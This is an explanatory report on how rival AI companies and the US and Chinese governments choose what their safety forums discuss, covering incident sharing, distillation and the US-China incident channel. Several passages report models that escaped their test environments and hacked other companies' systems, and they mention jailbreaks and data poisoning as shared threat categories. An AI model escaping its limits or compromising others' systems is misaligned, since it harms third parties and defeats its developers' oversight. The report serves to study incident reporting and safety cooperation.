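# Agenda design for AI safety cooperation among rival developers and states

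## What an agenda decides when rivals cooperate

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Much of this work happens within individual companies and countries, but since about 2023, companies competing to build the most capable models have also begun to meet about it, as have governments that regard each other as strategic rivals. Before such a meeting can achieve anything, someone has to decide what the participants will discuss. Methods for testing models are fairly easy to include. Military use and restrictions on the sale of advanced chips are harder to include because they affect the interests over which the participants compete, and a participant may leave rather than discuss them.

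The rival companies are the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded in 2023. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists them as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among states, the main rivals are the United States and China. Their leaders agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

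Representatives of 170 countries attended the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). That autumn, representatives of 21 countries signed a call for control of frontier AI, and representatives of nine more soon joined them. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* called their absence conspicuous.

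### Why competitors meet at all

Rival developers have a reason to meet because an accident at one can harm another. In the summer of 2026, security researchers at OpenAI ran an evaluation whose safeguards were too weak to stop the models under test from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). This suggests a second reason to meet, since some of these firms apparently learned what their own systems had done only after a competitor's failure came to light.

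Misuse gives companies a similar reason. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, may well work on more than one company's model, and whoever finds it first knows something the others don't. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, and that these helped make their models safer. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the exchanges helped.

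*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) collects some older precedents for cooperation between states from other strategic technologies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides stood to gain from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Other cases had more to do with mistrust. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, so they have to guess less about what a neighbour is preparing.

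The corresponding fear with AI is that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has argued that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

Rivals that cooperate on safety are still rivals. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that joint safety work can advance a competitor's capabilities or expose secrets. Permissive action links were an easy case because the useful part could be cleanly separated from the sensitive part. Much of the argument about agendas concerns subjects where the two cannot be cleanly separated.

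### Forum, mandate and agenda

A *forum* is any standing arrangement in which rivals meet or exchange information, from a treaty body to an industry association. Its *mandate* is the founding text that defines which subjects it may take up. Its *agenda* is the set of subjects it actually takes up, including any that the mandate only arguably covers.

A forum's agenda can be much narrower than its mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Global Dialogue, lists seven subjects, among them safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, and open-source software and models. It lets two co-chairs, appointed by the Assembly's president for each annual meeting, choose the main topics. Since the meeting lasts two days at most, the co-chairs have a good deal of power over what receives serious attention.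 The Frontier Model Forum began with a mandate to build channels among companies, governments and other interested parties on AI safety and risks in general. But the agreement described in its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) restricts the exchange to member firms and to three categories of information.

A *contentious issue* is a subject on which members' interests conflict so sharply that raising it may end or stall the cooperation. A subject can be difficult without being contentious, since rivals can work on a hard technical problem without quarrelling over it. American export controls on advanced chips are contentious. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States designed them to safeguard its advantage in AI by restricting Chinese access. A gain for one government on this subject is therefore close to a loss for the other.

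### Four ways to keep a subject off the agenda

Members can bar subjects from discussion by writing an *exclusion clause* into the founding text. Article X of the *Charter of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation* (SAARC), which India, Pakistan and five neighbours signed in 1985, provides that "Bilateral and contentious issues shall be excluded from the deliberations." This wording could cover almost any quarrel between members. Other exclusions are narrower. A footnote in the Arctic Council's founding declaration (1996) rules out only military security, and the UN General Assembly limited its AI dialogue to the non-military domain.

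Under an *exemption*, a subject stays within the forum's scope, but a member need not apply the common rules to it. The usual ground is national security. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) contains both an exemption and an exclusion. A state that joins need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded altogether. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to AI that its domestic security service uses, but the convention does not cover its army's defence systems.

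Members can also move a subject to another channel, but this helps only if the states it concerns take part there. When the UN kept military AI out of the Global Dialogue, the General Assembly set up separate informal exchanges on it. The UN recorded the vote as 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that when governments met in Geneva in June 2026, the United States did not attend and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. One application raised at the meeting was a targeting system that American forces had used against Iran earlier that year.

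Such moves have become easier as forums have multiplied. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that AI was on the agendas of intergovernmental bodies inside and outside the UN during 2025. A government that doesn't want a subject discussed in one forum can usually suggest another forum.

The last way is silence by custom, which needs no rule. The standard example is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Thompson and Chong (2020), in *Built for Trust, Not for Conflict*, describe it as a body built for trust among its members, whose officials settle many disputes informally, outside the formal sessions. According to *Management of Intra-Group Conflicts in ASEAN*, the members kept conflict management off the early agenda and looked to bilateral channels for it, so custom and assignment overlapped from the start. Members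 can depart from a custom without amending a clause, but Thompson and Chong judge that ASEAN is poorly equipped for any dispute that its members can't settle informally.

A determined speaker can still raise a subject that the agenda excludes. Opening the Global Dialogue in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that the meeting was about civilian AI, but added that "AI does not respect that line" and demanded a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The clause limiting the Dialogue to civilian AI meant that it had no mandate to act on his demand.

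### Sharing, reporting and responding

Once a subject is on the agenda, members still have to decide what they will do about it. Two rivals may both favour "exchanging information" on accidents and have quite different activities in mind. An *incident*, here, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 separates three activities that people often run together:

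| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually before anything has gone wrong | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the incident and repairing the damage |

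The OpenAI evaluation of 2026 illustrates how information sharing, incident reporting and incident response differ. Warning competitors before the test that models had been finding ways around their restrictions would have been information sharing. Formally notifying a regulator afterwards would have been incident reporting. Incident response would have meant working with the other company to remove the models while they were still in its systems.

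A forum that confuses these activities can damage all of them. Information sharing is mostly voluntary and depends on trust, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to a legal duty to report. Such a duty also does not provide the staff or procedures needed to handle an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum would also keep most near misses, events that could have become incidents, out of formal reporting. It argues that voluntary channels handle them better and that very broad duties would make serious cases harder to pick out. Its members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties. Even so, the Forum is right that reporting duties can discourage candour, and this would apply to governments too.

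A company that tells its *competitors* about its own accident fits the scheme less well. Two proposals from 2026 are of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed in August for confidentially reporting security incidents and near misses and analysing them jointly. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the exchange, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that probed a boundary and failed. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot for sharing lessons from serious failures and near misses, much as international aviation does. Both proposals combine the subject matter of incident reporting with the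 purpose of information sharing.

The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September seems closest to incident response, at least if its main use is to prevent misunderstandings while an event is unfolding. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. Until the two governments define the term, officials on either side could reasonably doubt whether a given event was a reason to call.

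### The trade-off

Including disputed issues in an agenda may make it more useful, because the dangers that matter may be among them, but it also makes the agenda harder to agree on and sustain.

The South Pacific Commission faced both halves of this problem decades ago. It was to advise on welfare and development in the region's territories, and its sponsors, Australia and New Zealand, had ruled out any consideration of political or security matters, according to a parliamentary paper of the New Zealand House of Representatives (1947). France, a member, tested nuclear weapons in Polynesia. At one session of the South Pacific Conference, which brought the islands' delegates together under the Commission, the chairman, S. M. Koya of Fiji, allowed discussion of the tests as a health question, and the French delegate walked out. According to a report for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the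 islanders backed away from the confrontation, but at the same conference they won significant control over the health, education and economic development programmes. In a statement in the PM Transcripts about a French walkout over a Cook Islands resolution against the tests, the Australian government called the incident unfortunate and said Australia valued French participation.

In August 1971, leaders of the region's self-governing states, with Australia and New Zealand, took up the subject at the first South Pacific Forum. New Zealand Press Association's *Pacific Leaders Criticise Tests* reports that they passed a resolution of "deep regret" and sent their protest to the French government through the New Zealand embassy in Paris. They could now speak plainly about France's tests, but France did not belong to the Forum, so its government was no longer present to hear them.

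On AI, the Frontier Model Forum argues for a narrow agenda. It says a short list of well-defined risks brings together specialists who can act on the information, and that they keep coming because what they receive is useful. The Forum also says its first year of sharing went well. That is some evidence for a narrow agenda, but it doesn't show much about contentious issues, because the members had picked subjects on which they already expected to agree. Guterres identified a drawback of narrow agendas when he told the Dialogue that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. A forum limited to civilian uses may do careful work on a model but contribute nothing on its most dangerous use.

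Which agenda serves rivals better depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether cooperation spreads from easy subjects to hard ones. If rivals who begin with testing methods later find it easier to discuss accidents or weapons, a narrow start only delays the harder discussions. The second is whether excluding hard subjects protects a forum in a crisis. If the forum stops meeting anyway when relations turn bad, its members have given up those subjects without gaining the stability they wanted. The third is whether rivals will report their own accidents. If every member waits for another to speak first, they may report nothing even when incidents are the first item on the agenda.

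## What rival AI companies discuss and what they leave out

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of announcements. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, still counted six members when he addressed a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and representatives of the members make up its operating board, according to its website. The companies that decide what it discusses therefore also have secrets to protect.

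The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, show that their own safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every general-purpose model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can qualify without having the best current model. The published criteria don't exclude Chinese developers, but all six members are American.

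### What the 2025 agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' specialists and lawyers what competitors could tell one another. It also made some trial runs, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025. The agreement's stated purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

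Members may share information in three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that someone could exploit in a model. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members may identify suspected attackers, describe their methods and pass on technical traces that help others recognise an attack.
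- *Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

Capabilities of concern are probably the most commercially sensitive category. A company that warns its rivals that its new model can break into well-defended networks also reveals something about how far its research has progressed.

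The agreement limits how recipients may use such knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses. A company may use what it learns to detect threats, prepare for incidents, test models, strengthen safeguards, monitor for intrusions and look for weaknesses in its own systems. It may also use it for safety research, internal safety policy and the safety-specific parts of model development. The list does not include selling a product or making a model more capable.

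This kind of restriction is hard to enforce. The permitted development work includes generating artificial training examples to close a known safety gap, and the engineers who do that may well work alongside those who make the model more capable. The brief does not explain how the Forum would detect a member that used a competitor's disclosure to improve its product. Presumably the main deterrent is that the other members would stop sharing anything with it.

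### The record so far

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared information in all three categories and that the agreement had helped them produce joint guidance and test data on *dual-use prompts*. These are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a doctor or from someone planning an attack, and each developer has to decide how its model should answer.

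The update gives no figures, no example of one company's warning leading another to fix something, and no names of the members that supplied the material. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief gave no example either. Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed account of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a simple count of findings would help them very little. Without one, the Forum's description could fit six companies passing hundreds of findings to one another every month, or one or two companies handing over a few old ones.

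The Frontier Model Forum's exchange still falls short of its founding mandate, which extended to governments. In February the Forum planned to widen the exchange, starting with a pilot for other frontier developers, and in May it was still exploring what it might share with governments. Outsiders have had a larger role in the Forum's published work. For example, it is taking comments from outside experts on a jailbreak framework until 21 December 2026.

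### Beyond the published scope

Neither the three categories nor the nine uses include release dates, the pace of development, prices or training methods. Prices have little to do with safety, but release dates matter a good deal because a company that expects a competitor to launch next month has a reason to cut its own testing short. Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but they can also cause dangerous flaws that a competitor using a similar method would want to know about.

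The Forum's public documents describe what the agreement covers but do not list forbidden subjects, so members have not necessarily banned a subject that the published scope omits. Members also attend workshops together, and nothing published would stop them from talking privately. Competition law gives them a separate reason not to discuss prices and launch plans, so their silence on these may have little to do with the Forum.

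The pace of AI progress does come up. Meserole spent a good part of the June testimony arguing that models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had risen along a predictable trend and should have surprised nobody. But measuring that trend is different from agreeing to slow it, and the Forum has published nothing to suggest that members use the group to negotiate how fast AI should advance.

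The Forum's categories don't clearly cover accidents. If a model escapes its limits during a test, its developer could report the escape as a capability of concern, since "model autonomy" is one of the Forum's examples, and could also report the weakness the model exploited. But the categories concern what models can do and how people attack them, so a member could share both facts and omit the most embarrassing one, how its staff came to run the test without adequate safeguards. The permitted use called "incident response" doesn't resolve this, because it covers plans that a company makes in advance.

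### Is copying a safety problem?

In April 2026 some members were reportedly using the Forum for a subject with obvious commercial stakes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. The method was *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer might send a leading model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. American companies call this "adversarial" when it violates their terms of service.

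The report relies on unnamed sources and covers only three of the six members. Two months later, though, Meserole told the House subcommittee on the record that adversarial distillation made every other cyber threat from frontier AI worse. The Forum therefore regards copying as part of its subject, whatever information its members have shared about it.

On a generous reading, the published scope also covers copying. Threats include attempts at unauthorised access to a model. A company that opens accounts in breach of the terms of service to harvest answers is arguably making such an attempt. Members may use shared information to improve the systems that detect unauthorised access, which is roughly what Bloomberg described.

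Meserole argues that distillation is a safety problem because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could then build stronger models sooner, and hackers linked to their governments could use those models against the United States. If the copier also releases its model openly, criminals anywhere can use it with no safeguards to stop them.

This argument is reasonable up to a point, but openly releasing a capable model without safeguards is just as dangerous if its developer trained it without copying. A copier could also add its own safeguards, which would largely remove the worry about open release, but the American companies would still lose business to a cheaper competitor. The danger from foreign rivals is a matter of American national security, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to recognise it as a safety problem. Distillation seems to be both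 a safety issue and a commercial one, with the commercial interest strong enough to have brought these companies together on its own.

If so, members may be choosing subjects on which their interests align, rather than separating safety from commerce. Release dates are missing from the published scope even though they affect safety, and at least three members reportedly work together against copying, which affects revenue. An outsider that copies one leading model can copy the others, so each developer gains from a warning. But a launch date that gives one member an advantage usually hurts another.

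This choice would make it harder for the Forum, or something like it, to include Chinese companies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that an announcement about distillation also included an argument for American export controls on AI chips, a contentious issue between the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese developer would be joining a forum where some members had treated companies like it as the threat.

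American lawmakers have begun to group the subjects the same way. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exception to competition law that would let AI companies share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Meserole had asked in June for clearer legal guidance on information sharing and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, so members may be unsure how much they can legally share.

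### An exchange for accidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026, would focus on accidents, with incidents and near misses reported in confidence. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the proposal, with contributors including the chipmaker NVIDIA, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firm CrowdStrike and the software company Red Hat. OpenAI's models had broken into another contributor, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that summer. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft for comment.

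Cybersecurity Dive reports the deadlines that members would have to meet:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Report the incident to the exchange |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |

The duty to publish differs greatly from the practice of the Frontier Model Forum, which has released nothing about individual cases. It also conflicts somewhat with the promise of confidentiality. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) uses as an example NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and keeps reports confidential. A company that had to publish an account of its own failure within a month would be much more exposed than someone who reports to that system, unless the company relied heavily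 on the exceptions.

When someone reports an ordinary software flaw, the maker issues a patch and the flaw receives an identifying number. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that this routine fails for AI agents, because a model that finds and uses access it should never have reached may leave nothing to patch. The SAFE draft therefore proposes reviewing everything around the model as well as the model itself, including its safeguards, tools and monitoring, and the people in charge. A member of the Frontier Model Forum could leave out information about these and still comply with the Forum's published categories. SAFE could use the reviews to publish tests and detection rules for other companies to reuse.

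The weak point of the proposed exchange for learning from accidents is that it would start without OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose accidents had done most to prompt it. As Cybersecurity Dive noted, neither company was a member of the alliance, although models from both had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Microsoft among the members, along with Amazon, which joined on the day of the announcement.

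OpenAI and Anthropic may have stayed out of the alliance because it promotes open tools and their leading models are proprietary, so their absence doesn't show that they refuse to report accidents. SAFE was also only a draft, and they could join later. Still, a company can hardly expect much influence over reporting rules if it doesn't belong to the alliance writing them and its models have harmed some of the members.

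### The laboratories' own standards body

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a body whose rules they would write themselves. Claims Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the planned body as self-regulatory and modelled on an American financial regulator.

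Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's planned AI safety group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, which is easy to confuse with SAFE. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

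In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the planned authority, SAFA, is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal agency, and the three companies originally wanted federal oversight for SAFA too. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, SAFA would lack an important part of what makes FINRA more than a membership association, and the companies have not publicly settled how SAFA would enforce anything.

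*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, lists four planned subjects. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. This last subject could be the most uncomfortable of the four because it would prompt comparisons between what each company promised and what it did.

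The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some, but some members doubted that the center had the resources. The group also had to decide whose models to test. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. 李 also reports a fear that the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models who had no say in its standards. Even a testing rule that improves safety can be more expensive for a small competitor to follow than for Google.

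The reported list omits the pace of development, even though the companies' leaders were discussing it in public that same month. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* found that talks on a standards body had begun before the essay appeared, so the subject may have come up too late to be included. Stan reports that Altman later told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

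Even so, requiring tests before release would affect release dates indirectly. A developer could not launch a model until it passed, so a demanding test could slow every member without any of them discussing a timetable. Companies may find it easier to agree on such a test than to agree directly to delay releases.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 brought in a wider group. It calls for each company to set up internal safety controls and a team to check them, appoint an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. It also calls for the companies to meet regularly to develop standards (Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*). The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, but the signatories have since agreed to have the team and auditor in place by 31 December and minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met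 with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Meta and Nvidia signed the "super intelligence" accord alongside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation, and 李 reports that their opposition helped stall an earlier executive order. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

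In the table below, "absent" means that a subject does not appear in the public descriptions of an arrangement. Participants may still discuss it privately.

| Arrangement | Members | Subjects included | Subjects absent | Treatment of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern; reportedly distillation | Release dates, pace of development, prices, training methods | No category of their own; members may share related flaws or capabilities |
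| SAFE (draft, August 2026) | Proposed by an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA; OpenAI and Anthropic outside it | Security incidents, near misses, recurring failures of controls | Release dates, pace of development, prices | Confidential report within four business days; preliminary public report within 30 days |
| SAFA (planned, name tentative) | Planned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; wider membership undecided | Testing before release, incident reporting, existing voluntary commitments, accreditation of auditors | Pace of development, prices | Common reporting rules planned; enforcement undecided |
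| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, external audits, board oversight, shared standards | Release dates, pace of development, exchange of incident reports | Each company finds and fixes its own problems, and its board committee oversees the work |

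## What rival states discuss and what they leave out

The United States and China have not published a list of what their AI talks cover, although the Frontier Model Forum has published one for its members' exchange. Outsiders have to infer the agenda from short statements that each government writes separately and from what officials tell reporters before and after each meeting. The two governments' accounts often differ, and if only one mentions a subject, the other may well not have accepted it.

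### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the talks probably did not cover decisions to use nuclear weapons.

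Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a regional summit in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House and an official Chinese summary. American officials had spent months trying to draw China into nuclear arms talks, with little success, so even this limited agreement was new. It was also easy to make, since neither government had expressed any wish to let AI launch its missiles. On other military uses of AI, the leaders called only for prudence and responsibility, and it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

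### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Gong (2026), in *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*, reported the announcement by Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, who said the two leading AI powers should work together to promote the technology's development and improve its governance.

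Misuse by outsiders seems to have been the first danger to interest both governments. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. Democrats on the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed the news that the two countries would discuss how to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. They also asked for a briefing on the full scope of the talks, so the administration had apparently not explained it to them.

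Terrorists are a convenient subject for rivals because neither has to concede anything to the other. These descriptions of the Beijing plan left out how the two governments might use AI against each other.

The governments also presented the summit as a whole differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) promoted benefits for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and concluded that China was promoting a doctrine. Both governments promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu considered useful to both. An AI dialogue could start quickly under such a phrase, but its organisers would still have to decide what it was for.

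### New York, September 2026

The expected agenda grew over the summer. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington that autumn. American complaints about distillation would fit under intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

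A Reuters report of 7 September, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), cited two people briefed on the plans who said that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side. One of them said the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks. The proposal resembles the Frontier Model Forum's exchange on threats, but it would include the Chinese companies that some Forum members were reportedly using that exchange to guard against. A White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

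The two sides met in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and presented them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. AI safety was therefore close to the tariff negotiations, and a finance minister was responsible for it on the American side. This makes *issue linkage* easier, meaning that the two sides can negotiate several subjects together and make a concession on one in exchange for a gain on another.

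Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that export controls on chips were not part of the AI talks. Negotiators may still have discussed chips as a trade issue, but his statement suggests that the American government did not intend to offer the most obvious bargain, which was to relax the controls in return for cooperation on safety.

### Washington, four days later

Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September. He urged safeguards for AI, while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials had, however, announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

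The published American and Chinese accounts of the AI outcome are close. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same two items in almost the same words. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both among the outcomes.

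It probably helped that the governments had so little to describe. "Risks and benefits" could cover almost any subject, and neither account of the AI outcome mentioned cyberattacks, intellectual property or chips, all of which had come up in the preparations. It was also unclear when the dialogue had started. Both governments wrote of the "next" round, which implied that New York had been the first, while Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural.

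The clearest difference was over what to call the technology. The White House called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump dislikes because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own statements. The Trump administration uses its term for AI in general, so the two names probably cover the same systems. Many researchers, however, reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a written definition of an "SI incident" would have to make clear that it also covered today's models.

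Military matters went to a different channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the United States and China also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, which China listed separately from the AI incident channel. Trump also told reporters he was not looking to open American AI up to China, which limited the new dialogue before it had properly begun.

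In the following weeks each government described the agenda it wanted. Bessent said later talks could deal with autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). These two statements describe much the same agenda.

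In October, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Wang had also called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that would apply worldwide. Guo had already said that the United Nations should have a central role. Trump has flatly rejected these proposals. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Global rules therefore seem to be a Chinese item that never reached the shared agenda, much as the American side kept export controls off it.

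### Bessent's programme

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account so far of what the dialogue would do. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. They would also set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent presented these measures as protection against shared risks and misunderstanding between the two systems.

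The programme is more technical than the ideas that circulated in the summer. Reports of the speech mention neither intellectual property nor the plan for laboratories to police themselves. Specialists from both countries could do practical work on testing before release, but "human judgement" could mean anything from an emergency stop button to a ban on certain weapons.

The programme was also American. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list testing before release or human authority over important decisions. China may not object to either, and Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. China's position on testing is harder to judge, because nothing it had published by then showed whether it wanted American officials to know how Chinese laboratories test their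 models.

### Chips and weapons at Shenzhen

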